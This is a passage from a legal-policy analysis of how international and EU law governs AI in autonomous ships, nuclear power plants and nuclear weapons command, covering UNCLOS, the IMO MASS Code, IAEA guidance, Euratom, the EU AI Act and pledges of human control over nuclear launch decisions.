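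Friedman also raises concerns about innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to pass through a state's territorial sea without permission. Under Article 19 of UNCLOS, a ship loses this right if it threatens the coastal state's security, and the listed threats include collecting information and interfering with communications. An autonomous ship's sensors record its surroundings. Friedman is right that the code deals mainly with threats to the ship. The final text also protects other vessels, people and infrastructure from physical harm, but it does not limit what the ship may record about the coast, and it requires the ship to store its operating data for at least 30 days.

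Even so, the legal risk seems small. Article 19 lists acts "aimed at" collecting information or interfering with communications, so using a camera to avoid collisions would not normally count. A suspicious coastal state could still rely on the article's general reference to its security.

The adopted resolution urges governments to facilitate autonomous ships if they are satisfied that the ships comply with the code and with "any additional measures" needed for safety in their own jurisdictions. But under UNCLOS, a foreign ship in innocent passage does not have to satisfy the coastal state first, and that state may not impose requirements that in practice deny passage. The resolution cannot take away this right, but a government that wanted to keep autonomous ships out would cite the resolution.

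Friedman also notes that UNCLOS defines pollution as something humans introduce into the sea, and asks whether a spill caused by software would count. It almost certainly would. The definition covers what people introduce "directly or indirectly", and a company that sends out a ship whose software runs it aground introduces the pollution indirectly. Article 194 covers unintentional discharges, and MARPOL, IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships, defines a discharge as any release, "howsoever caused". Friedman's point has force only under Article 19, where pollution must be "wilful and serious" to end innocent passage, because it would be hard to prove that a spill was wilful if no person chose it.

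The last objection concerns the agreement on high-seas biodiversity, which entered into force on 17 January 2026. It requires states to assess the environmental impact of some activities they control there, and Friedman expects this to go beyond what the code requires. The agreement requires a first screening when an activity's effects are "unknown or poorly understood", which a campaigner could say of crewless ships. The two sets of rules do overlap, but the agreement deals with this by excusing a state from a new assessment if another body's rules have already led to an equivalent one. A flag State would point to the code's risk assessment, which covers the environment but only ship by ship, and other parties might not accept that as equivalent.

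Careful reading can therefore resolve most of Friedman's objections, but not the capability gap, because whether a master can actually take control of a ship within four minutes depends on staffing and design. Neves da Luz's argument also matters more for preventing accidents.

### One ship and four states

In the opening example, C was the flag state, A had the control centre and the port, and B was the coastal state. Suppose a company in state D wrote the steering software. One night the software misjudges the course of a fishing boat, and the ship sinks the boat and kills its crew.

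| State | May inspect | May stop the ship | May prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (flag) | The ship; the centre only with A's consent | Yes, by order or by withdrawing certificates | The master and operators, if it can get hold of them |
| A (centre and port) | The centre; the ship in port | In port; it can also close the centre | People in A, but perhaps only its own nationals after a collision on the high seas |
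| B (coast) | The ship, on narrow grounds during passage | If passage is not innocent, and in a few other cases | Those responsible for a collision in its territorial sea, if it can get hold of them |
| D (software) | The company | No | The company and its staff |

Under the code, the flag state, C, certifies the remote operations centre as well as the ship. C's officials have no power to enter a centre in A without A's consent because, as one delegation told the joint working group in 2024, a centre is not an extension of the flag state's territory. IMO's Legal Committee had concluded that the two states would need "appropriate arrangements" for effective oversight, but the working group saw no need to take the matter further, and the adopted code has no rule on the state where a centre is located. If the centre runs ships under five flags, five governments approve its staffing plan, and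 A has no defined role. A could nonetheless close the centre overnight under its own labour or cybersecurity law, leaving several ships at sea without a master. The code sets conditions for handing ships to another centre but does not oblige A to allow time for a handover.

A has considerably more power over the ship once it reaches port. The limits on port inspections protect SOLAS certificates, but the certificate under the voluntary code is not one of them. If C used the SOLAS exemption for novel features, the substitute safety measures must also be acceptable to the governments of the states the ship visits, so A can refuse them. The exemption clause does not cover the SOLAS chapter on navigation, but general international law also gives states wide freedom to set conditions for entering their ports. Unless a treaty guarantees C's ships access, A may turn the ship away even without a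 new AI treaty. France has much less freedom with an American airliner, because the Chicago Convention obliges it to recognise the airliner's certificate.

A's inspectors may still have trouble finding out how the ship works, since there may be nobody on board to ask. China raised this in 2024, and the working group passed it to the safety committee. The final code requires centres to be able to share certificates and other compliance documents. It gives the flag State and "other marine investigation authorities" access to the ship's logged data, but the quoted phrase may not include an ordinary port inspector.

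While the ship is passing, coastal state B can do little about its software. Article 21 of UNCLOS bars coastal states from applying their own rules on design, construction, manning or equipment to foreign ships in innocent passage, except to give effect to generally accepted international rules. A requirement for an independent audit of steering software is a rule on design or equipment, so B cannot impose it. At the committee's May session, one government reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, and Article 21 is the main obstacle to that claim. But the same article requires passing ships to obey the collision regulations, so B's best argument against a ship with no human lookout is Rule 5 of those regulations, which requires a proper lookout.

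**Prosecution.** If the collision happened in B's territorial sea, B can prosecute those responsible and arrest the ship to secure the families' civil claims. On a conventional ship the officer of the watch would be on board, but here the suspect is in A. B would have to request extradition, and many states refuse to extradite their own citizens.

If the ship sank the boat on the high seas, Article 97 of UNCLOS would allow only the flag State, or the state of which the accused is a national, to prosecute the master or "any other person in the service of the ship". Governments adopted this rule in 1958 to overturn the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which an international court had allowed Turkey to try a French officer after a collision at sea. The wording appears to include remote operators. If so, and the operator on duty in A was a Filipino citizen, only C and the Philippines could prosecute,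 even though the mistake happened in an office in A. A court in A might resist this reading because the rule was meant to protect ships' officers from arrest in foreign ports, and an operator who goes home after a shift does not need that protection.

The developers in D are not in the service of the ship in any ordinary sense, so Article 97 probably does not protect them. The code requires software to be auditable and traceable to its makers but gives D no role in ensuring this. C can refuse a certificate if the company will not open its records, but after an accident C may need D's courts to obtain those records.

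### Marine equipment and the AI Act

Under the EU's Marine Equipment Directive of 2014, radars, autopilots, electronic chart displays and other listed equipment on ships flagged in member states must meet IMO's requirements. An independent body assesses the equipment, which then carries a mark in the shape of a ship's wheel. Equipment on ships flagged outside the EU does not need the mark, even in EU ports.

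Like aviation law, the Marine Equipment Directive is in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so under Article 105 the European Commission need only take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical specifications for AI safety components. The Commission can write its own detailed rules for aviation, but it can do so for marine equipment only in exceptional cases, such as a serious threat to safety for which no adequate international standard exists. Normally the EU must pursue standards at IMO and similar bodies, and Article 105 also covers that work. The Act's effect on ship equipment therefore depends largely on what European governments can persuade the rest of IMO to accept.

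The directive covers only equipment that binding international rules require a flag State to approve. Those rules cover radar, but a complete autonomous navigation system appears only in the voluntary code. Such a system is therefore probably outside the directive, and so outside the Act's high-risk category for regulated products. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, does not include steering ships. A German company could thus let software steer a 200-metre ship without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although Germany would still have to approve the ship. Annex III does include software that monitors workers' behaviour and performance, so a program that checks whether the ship's remote operators are paying attention would probably be high-risk.

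This gap should close if IMO's binding code requires flag States to approve navigation systems, because the directive could then cover them.

### The route to a binding code

IMO plans to start work on the binding code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new SOLAS chapter. Several delegations told the committee's working group that this was unrealistic and proposed 2036. The group kept the 2030 adoption target but acknowledged that it might need revisiting.

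The new rules are meant to draw on an "experience-building phase", in which governments report how the voluntary code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May, so the code took effect without an agreed way of collecting the evidence. The task passed to the committee's next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The session's draft instructions cover a framework for the phase, a reporting template and a data repository.

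Governments and industry want different things from the exercise. Japan, which is running trials with four ships and two control centres, proposed a standard feedback form. One Sea, an industry alliance, sought strict deadlines and evidence on what is holding the technology back. Other participants warned against putting the 2030 date ahead of the quality of the rules, and some pointed out that many developing countries lack the expertise to oversee such ships. Neves da Luz proposes that the phase test the situations most likely to expose a capability gap, including failing connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships, and overrides under time pressure. Reports of near misses would then be more useful than a count of safe voyages. Shipowners have little reason to volunteer such reports, so the reporting template matters a good deal.

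A binding code would also shift power among the four states. SOLAS would then oblige A to accept C's certificate for the autonomous systems unless A had clear grounds to doubt it, so A would lose much of its present freedom to turn the ship away. B would gain the power to enforce the code against passing ships, because the code would become a generally accepted standard. Supervision of a centre in another country, which the draft instructions for December do not mention, would still need a separate rule.

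## AI in nuclear power plants: IAEA standards, Euratom and the EU AI Act

International rules on AI are weaker for nuclear reactors than for aircraft or ships. Aircraft and ships cross borders, and much of the work of ICAO and IMO is to make one state's certificate acceptable to another. Because a nuclear power plant stays in one country, governments have kept reactor licensing to themselves.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

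Governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and it entered into force in 1996. Each party must run a licensing system, give its regulator enough authority and money, and keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. The plant's operator has the main responsibility for safety. The preamble describes the convention as a commitment to the application of fundamental safety principles "rather than of detailed safety standards".

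Article 18 comes closest to a rule on AI. It requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure that the technologies in a plant's design are "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis". It would be hard to show that a neural network controlling a reactor meets any of these criteria, because no operator has experience with one, tests cannot cover every accident, and networks are as hard to analyse here as in aircraft. But each government judges for itself whether the tests are good enough.

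Other governments can only question that judgement. About every three years each party reports on its plants, the others send questions, and they all discuss the answers at a meeting whose debates are confidential. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, Article 29 requires them to consult at such a meeting, and the convention provides no tribunal. Ireland could take its complaint about Sellafield to arbitration only because it relied on other treaties, and a government worried about AI in a neighbour's reactor would have to do the same.

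The IAEA's safety standards are more detailed, but most states are free to depart from them. SSR-2/1, the agency's design requirements for nuclear power plants, contains nothing on machine learning, but its provisions on computer-based equipment would be hard for a machine-learning system to meet. Under these provisions, independent experts should assess the equipment, and designers should consider common-cause failure, in which one software fault disables several supposedly independent systems. If nobody can demonstrate with high confidence that the equipment is reliable enough, the plant needs a different kind of system to do the same job. Applied strictly, this last provision would require a conventional backup for any neural network in a safety system for the foreseeable future.

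### Where plants use AI

Operators already use AI for paperwork, planning and maintenance. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a technical report of September 2025, describes several plants where software sorts fault reports by severity. In a boiling water reactor, steam from the core drives the turbine directly, and water droplets in it can damage the turbine and expose workers to more radiation. Operators therefore use a model to predict these droplets when planning how to reload the fuel. Some utilities also use language models to search decades of inspection reports.

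Other uses are at the trial stage. Inspectors use ultrasound to check welds and the openings in a reactor vessel's lid. The scans produce large amounts of data but reveal very few flaws, so developers are testing neural networks that pick out the parts of the data worth a closer look. Researchers have also used a simulator to test a system that diagnoses faults for control room staff.

Nuclear plants make little use of AI in the functions that prevent accidents. *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), found only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear sites, particularly in support of safety-related functions. The systems that shut down a reactor still follow fixed rules, for example acting when pressure passes a set limit.

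Commercial reasons also slow adoption. According to the IAEA report, an AI tool that needs full supervision may not save any time. The operators who own the plant data often cannot build models themselves, and are reluctant to share the data with people who can. New reactor designs have no operating history, so their developers have to train models on simulations or data from older plants.

### The guidance and its status

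The IAEA published its 2025 report, the agency's longest document on AI in power plants, to exchange technical information rather than to set safety standards. The report presents the views of experts, not a consensus of member states. It leaves the safety and security of AI to a separate publication, which ONR was still helping the IAEA to write in April 2026.

The report suggests introducing autonomous systems in stages. Software would first advise operators while the plant ran as usual, then act under supervision, and finally act alone if it had performed well. This is sensible for everyday tasks but much less useful for responding to accidents, which hardly ever happen. As with airliners, testing in service would take too long. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, or some 75 years if the world's 400 or so reactors each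 needed one emergency shutdown a year. Simulated accidents can supply those demands much faster, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator, and a neural network may fail in a situation that nobody thought to simulate.

**The three regulators' principles.** *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC), addresses safety more directly. It sorts systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI decides by itself. The first two examples below are illustrations, and the others come from the paper.

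| Region | Effect of a failure on safety | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal or none | A person, with advice from AI | Searching old maintenance reports |
| 2 | Minimal or none | AI, with little or no supervision | Ordering routine spare parts |
| 3 | Possibly significant | A person, who has time to check the output | Helping to design a safety system |
| 4 | Possibly significant | AI, often too fast for people to check | Control and protection algorithms |

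The boundary between low and high risk is hard to draw. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance data and indicates that a plant can do less work on its turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can force the reactor to shut down. The software does not act directly on the reactor, but it increases the demands on the protection system, and each extra demand is another chance for that system to fail.

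According to the paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC, no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. This is a serious problem because nuclear engineers calculate the chance of a core melting by combining the failure rates of individual parts. The regulators' main answer is to rely on the equipment around the AI. If a conventional system limits the commands that an AI controller can send, and every command within those limits is safe, the reactor stays safe whatever the controller does. This works well for control, where engineers can often define a safe range in advance, but it does not help if the AI is itself the last line of defence.

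It also depends on the two systems being independent. Suppose each of two protection systems fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are unrelated, they fail together about once in a million demands. If both run the same trained network and the fault lies in its training, they can fail together nearly once in 1,000 demands. The regulators raise the same concern about AI systems installed at several reactor sites.

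The paper has no legal force. It states that it contains neither requirements nor guidance, and that if one of the three regulators accepts a use of AI, the others will not necessarily accept it. In aviation, France generally has to recognise an American certificate for an airliner. Countries have no such duty for reactors, so they do not have to accept an approval granted under another country's lax AI rules. The lack of a strong international rule is therefore less dangerous for reactors than for aircraft in this respect, though a plant can still put neighbouring countries at risk.

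In 2024 the American regulator, the NRC, reviewed how its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides apply to AI. It found the framework generally sufficient, with some areas that need clarifying, according to an NRC page last updated in November 2026. The NRC is also working with French and German experts on a shared method for using language software in the regulators' own oversight work, such as classifying incident reports, rather than in plants.

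**RegLab.** The most concrete international work has come from the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Its RegLab project brings together regulators, operators and developers to work through a hypothetical proposal before anyone applies for a licence. The first full exercise included organisations from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States. About 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025, according to the NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

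They examined a system that would monitor live data from many sensors and flag abnormal behaviour. It had four purposes: to detect faults early, to track the plant's changing level of risk, to schedule maintenance, and to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. The last is riskier than the others, because a missed anomaly that may be harmless in a reactor with a comfortable margin can cause an accident if the operator has reduced that margin because of the monitoring.

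The participants also drafted a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, and examined it in depth over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. ONR used a simple version in an exercise on AI that reads weld images and sorts nuclear waste. The applicant had to show that the requirements were adequately defined, that the system initially met them, and that it would continue to meet them. The third claim is the difficult one for machine learning, because sensors age and plants change after the training data is collected.

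According to the NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the RegLab participants concluded that explanations of an AI system's output are essential but not enough where the safety stakes are high. They said such systems still need defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to an accident. They also wanted well-governed data that represents the plant, and proposed working groups on testing standards and on the practical boundaries for AI. This agreement is useful because the regulators would otherwise each start from nothing. But they did not approve any system or commit to a common test, so an operator with a good RegLab case in Canada would still have to start again in France.

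The IAEA has a working group on AI with experts from 30 member states and seven task forces, one of them on safety and trustworthiness. The agency's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*, held in Vienna from 30 November to 4 December 2026, covered AI in plants operating now or within about five years. The agenda included autonomous operation and the safety classification of AI. The information sheet provided for presentations and working sessions but not for the adoption of a standard, so the meeting did not change the rules. Attendance was limited to members of the working group and states with nuclear power plants or well-advanced plans for them, so a state that has no nuclear programme but borders one that does could attend only by joining the group.

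### Annex III and electricity supply

The binding rules written specifically for AI in European nuclear plants come from a general law, the EU AI Act. Annex III of the Act classifies AI as high-risk if its makers intend it as a safety component in the supply of electricity, and makes no exception for nuclear power. The duties for these high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Systems already in use by then are largely exempt unless their operators change them significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Reactors often run for 60 years, so a system installed in November 2027 could remain exempt for a long time. This would depend largely on whether retraining the model counts as a significant change.

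The EU AI Act leaves unclear which AI in a nuclear plant is a safety component. Its general definition includes components whose failure endangers health and safety. Its preamble, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect it, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read strictly, this would make an alarm high-risk but leave out software that adjusts a reactor's power, because the plant cannot run without some such control. The software's failure could be far worse than the alarm's. The general definition is the better guide because it covers such failures and a preamble cannot override it.

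The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples for electricity, none of them nuclear. It classifies AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when the AI supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown. It excludes from that category AI that only warns grid operators of a possible outage as one precaution among several, and AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance.

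Judging by these examples, the RegLab system would probably not be high-risk when used to schedule maintenance. It should be high-risk when used to justify operating closer to the limits, because the plant's safety would then depend on the software. Early warning of faults could be classified either way. The Commission's reasoning on maintenance is also hard to reconcile with the three regulators' turbine example, in which a maintenance tool indirectly raises the risk to the reactor.

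The reasoning in the examples is inconsistent. One counts a warning system for weak bridges as a safety component partly because people can manage the bridges without it, while another excludes a maintenance tool because the infrastructure can function without it. National authorities will need a firmer basis for classifying AI in a reactor. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the Commission's guidance is not binding and that only the European Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

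### Euratom and the AI Act

Nuclear energy in the EU also falls under the Euratom treaty. Article 106a(3) of that treaty provides that the EU's two main treaties "shall not derogate from" it. Lawmakers adopted the AI Act under one of those main treaties, so the Act could not override a Euratom rule.

An operator could argue from this that the Act does not apply to reactor safety at all. The Court held in 2002 that Euratom's powers to protect health extend to the safety of nuclear installations. Euratom has since used those powers to adopt its 2009 nuclear safety directive, which governments strengthened in 2014 after the Fukushima accident. The directive requires independent regulators, defence in depth and a safety review of each plant at least every ten years. On this view, Euratom law already governs reactor safety, and the AI Act, as a general law, would intrude on it.

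One weakness of this argument is that the directive contains nothing on AI. Another is that Article 106a(3) protects Euratom's provisions, not every subject they touch. In 2019 the Court applied EU environmental assessment law to Belgium's decision to extend the life of two reactors at Doel. In 2020, when Austria challenged British state aid for the Hinkley Point C plant, it ruled that the general treaty's rules apply to nuclear energy where Euratom has no specific rules. Neither case settles the question, since Euratom has many more rules on safety than on state aid. But they make it likely that a plant operator will have to comply with both the AI Act and Euratom law. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* similarly describes the Act as supplementing, not replacing, energy law and technical safety rules in general.

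Human oversight is the most likely source of a real conflict, where one law demands what the other forbids. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system or stop it. Nuclear protection systems are designed with nearly the opposite aim. Under the IAEA's design requirements, a protection system must prevent operators from taking actions that would defeat it, and must work without their help in the first stage of an accident, when they may be confused or wrong.

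The AI Act's stop requirement can be reconciled with nuclear safety practice. Article 14 of the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the context, and the stop procedure must bring the AI to a halt "in a safe state". A designer could let operators switch off the AI and have a conventional system shut down the reactor whenever they do. Operators could then always stop the AI, but not in a way that kept the reactor running without protection. An authority that insisted on a simple override button would be misreading the Act and would create a conflict with nuclear safety practice. If a Euratom rule did contradict the Act, Article 106a(3) of the Euratom Treaty would give the Euratom rule priority.

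The remaining problem is duplication. A nuclear regulator would review the system as part of the plant's licence. The AI's provider would separately have to assess it against the Act, prepare technical documentation and register it, and the authority that enforces the Act could ask for the evidence. The provider can do the assessment without an outside body, so the Act does not create a second licensing procedure. Letting the nuclear regulator enforce the Act at nuclear sites would still help, since few other authorities employ people who can judge whether a reactor's AI is safe.

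EU lawmakers avoided this overlap in aviation by leaving the high-risk requirements to the sector's own rule-makers. They did not do the same for nuclear plants: the Act's Annex I lists no Euratom law, and the 2026 amendments, which gave machinery similar treatment to aviation, did not change this. The supplier of a reactor's AI safety system will therefore probably have to meet the requirements directly from December 2027. This leaves nuclear power, the sector with the weakest international rules, the most directly exposed to the general AI law within the EU.

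A Euratom rule on AI would be a tidier solution. Without one, EU governments could use the peer reviews required by the nuclear safety directive, in which they examine one another's plants on a chosen topic at least every six years. The first review, in 2017, covered ageing equipment and the second, in 2023, covered fire protection, so the next is due by 2029. If governments chose AI as the topic, they would have to compare their approvals in detail, which no other international procedure now requires.

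### Reactors on ships and floating plants

The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only "land-based" civil power plants. A reactor that drives a ship, other than a warship, falls under chapter VIII of SOLAS. The flag State approves the reactor installation, and its safety assessment must reach the governments of the ports the ship will visit well before it arrives. Those governments may carry out special checks for radiation and other hazards.

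IMO added more detail in 1981 with its non-binding *Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships*. The code was written for conventional ships with pressurised water reactors, the type in most nuclear plants on land. Several companies now want to use other designs, such as reactors cooled by molten salt, and to run them with few crew. IMO agreed in 2025 to revise the code. The IAEA is cooperating with IMO and has its own project, Atomic Technologies Licensed for Applications at Sea (ATLAS), to work out how safety, security and safeguards rules should apply to such reactors.

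Floating power plants fit neither regime well. Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, a barge with two reactors, has supplied the Arctic town of Pevek since 2019. It is not land-based in the ordinary sense, though a barge moored to the shore and connected to its grid could arguably count. SOLAS generally excludes ships without engines to propel them, so chapter VIII probably does not apply either. The safety of such a plant's AI would then depend almost entirely on the law of the state that licensed it. The AI Act's electricity rules would also apply to a barge supplying an EU country, but not to a reactor that only propelled a container ship.

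Suppose a shipping company wants AI to control the reactor on such a container ship, with engineers supervising from shore. Under SOLAS, the flag State's maritime authority would have to approve the control system as part of the reactor installation. Many of the largest registries, such as Liberia and the Marshall Islands, have never licensed a power reactor. The flag State could rely on the nuclear regulator of the country that built the reactor, but other regulators need not accept that regulator's judgement. The Canadian, British and American regulators have made clear that they need not accept one another's judgements.

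Each port state would therefore make its own decision. Its nuclear regulator could ask for the training data and refuse entry if the response was poor. This would protect the port well but make regular trade difficult. The United States handled the problem in the 1960s by negotiating agreements with individual countries before its nuclear merchant ship, the *Savannah*, visited them. A coastal state on the route would have much less say. Under the law of the sea, it can confine nuclear ships to set sea lanes and require them to carry the documents and take the precautions set by international agreements. As with steering software, it cannot impose its own design rules. The voluntary MASS Code would not settle the matter, because it was not written for reactors.

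The IAEA has expertise in reactors but cannot bind states. IMO has little such expertise but can make IAEA rules binding, as it already does for radioactive cargo. The IAEA writes the packaging rules, IMO includes them in its dangerous goods code, and SOLAS makes the code compulsory. The same arrangement could work for AI that controls a ship's reactor, once the IAEA has requirements on AI for IMO to adopt. Reactors at sea would then be subject to a binding international rule on AI, while those on land would still be covered only by non-binding guidance.

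## AI in nuclear weapons command

Most international rules on AI in reactors are weak, and all of them apply only to civilian installations. They do not cover nuclear weapons or the system a government uses to control them, known as nuclear command, control and communications. This system includes the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the people and computers that interpret their signals, the leader who decides whether to fire, and the links that carry the order to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Militaries could use AI at any of these stages, and a serious error could start a nuclear war. No treaty contains a rule written for AI in this system.

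### What the AI laws and sector bodies leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that companies sell or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. A contractor that writes missile-warning software for the French armed forces therefore has no duties under the Act for that software. If it sold the same program to a civilian space agency, the Act could apply to that sale. The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

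Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes matters of national defence entirely, so the convention's conflict clause does not apply to nuclear weapons command. The exemption for national security is narrower. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their security interests, but those activities must still respect international law.

IMO's MASS Code excludes warships, including submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A binding version under SOLAS would probably do the same, because SOLAS itself exempts warships. The Chicago Convention likewise excludes military aircraft, including nuclear bombers.

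IAEA safeguards come closest to covering nuclear weapons, but they track nuclear material, and inspectors have no mandate to examine the software that controls a finished weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires these inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) voluntarily accept inspections at civilian sites.

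None of these instruments applies to nuclear command, so they cannot conflict over it. Governments created most of this gap deliberately.

### The binding rules that remain

The NPT has 191 parties. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". Letting software launch missiles would probably not count as a transfer of control, because the negotiators were thinking of other states and alliances, and a military's own software is part of that military. Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that these negotiations must lead to disarmament (Rauf, 2026, *The Bomb Wins Again*). Disarmament would eventually remove the problem, but the treaty has no rules on command systems in the meantime. India, Israel and Pakistan never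 joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The law of armed conflict binds all nine nuclear-armed states. Their forces must distinguish military targets from civilians and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate this law, but it could not decide whether that was true in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Governments build nuclear command systems largely for that case. The law also applies to the attack but sets no standard for the warning software that prompted it.

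Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, which might include some military AI. The United States, India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined the protocol, and Britain and France joined on the understanding that its new rules cover only conventional weapons.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Rauf wrote that, for the first time since 1972, no agreed ceilings, inspections or data exchanges cover the two countries' roughly 10,000 warheads. The treaty limited missiles, bombers and warheads, so it would not have restricted AI in command systems. But its inspections gave the two militaries practice in checking each other's claims, and any agreement on AI would need such checks.

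A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union fits AI surprisingly well. The two countries agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, in a way that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date. If an American AI program mistook a satellite for a missile during a crisis, Washington could well have to tell Moscow. However, the agreement covers only two countries, and each improves its safeguards "as it deems necessary".

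The UN Security Council could in theory impose a rule on all states, but the five members that can veto its decisions are also the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT.

### Pledges by the nuclear powers

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this from the White House's summary of their meeting. The pledge covers only the decision itself, not the warnings and advice that lead to it. It is a political statement, and no treaty backs it.

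Later American and Chinese statements are broader in subject but looser in wording. When Xi visited President Trump in September 2026, the Chinese summary affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", according to Lonergan. The American summary announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch is surely a major operation. Requiring a human to be involved is weaker than requiring human control, because someone who only passes on a message is involved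 but may have no power to refuse.

France and Britain have committed more broadly to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" could extend the commitment to warning systems, though each government decides which actions are critical.

### The General Assembly resolution

Most governments want more than these pledges. In UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), they demanded that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They also asked these states to tell relevant forums how they carry out these policies, voluntarily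 and without prejudice to national security.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea) voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state supported it. China, India and Pakistan therefore did not back it either. China's position is a little surprising, since the resolution quotes China's 2024 statement with approval.

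The clearest American objection was to a companion resolution on military AI in general. The US delegation saw it as a step towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The association considered the US vote against resolution 80/23 consistent with that outlook. France and Britain may also have disliked the breadth of resolution 80/23, which covers entire systems, because they have promised human control only over critical actions. In any case, the Assembly's "demand" is legally a recommendation.

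### The 2026 review conference and the A Coruña summit

NPT parties review the treaty about every five years and adopt any outcome by consensus. At the conference of April and May 2026, the first draft called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Several delegations wanted it to mention decisions to use the weapons and to cover AI in command systems more fully, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Supporters of some version of the wording included Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the conference president removed it.

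Sethi and Samudra (2026) concluded in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. This may be true of Russia, but it is harder to show for the others. Rauf, who is very critical of all five nuclear powers, wrote that only Russia had opposed the AI wording in earlier drafts. France, Britain, China and the United States had already made their own pledges.

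The final draft kept only a reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The president never submitted the draft for adoption, mainly because Iran and the United States disagreed over a sentence about Iran. The human-control wording would therefore probably have failed even without Russia's objection. The next review conference is in 2031.

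A separate series of summits on military AI has also lost support. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its non-binding declaration (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). More joined later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45, of which only France, Britain and Pakistan have nuclear weapons. More than 60 countries had endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026). The A Coruña declaration was the first in the series that neither the United States nor China supported.

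### The decision and the steps before it

The main dispute is whether a pledge of human control over the launch decision is enough. This narrow pledge rules out the most frightening design, a machine that launches by itself, and leaders can make it without describing their systems to an enemy. It is also the only wording on AI and nuclear weapons that Washington and Beijing have agreed on.

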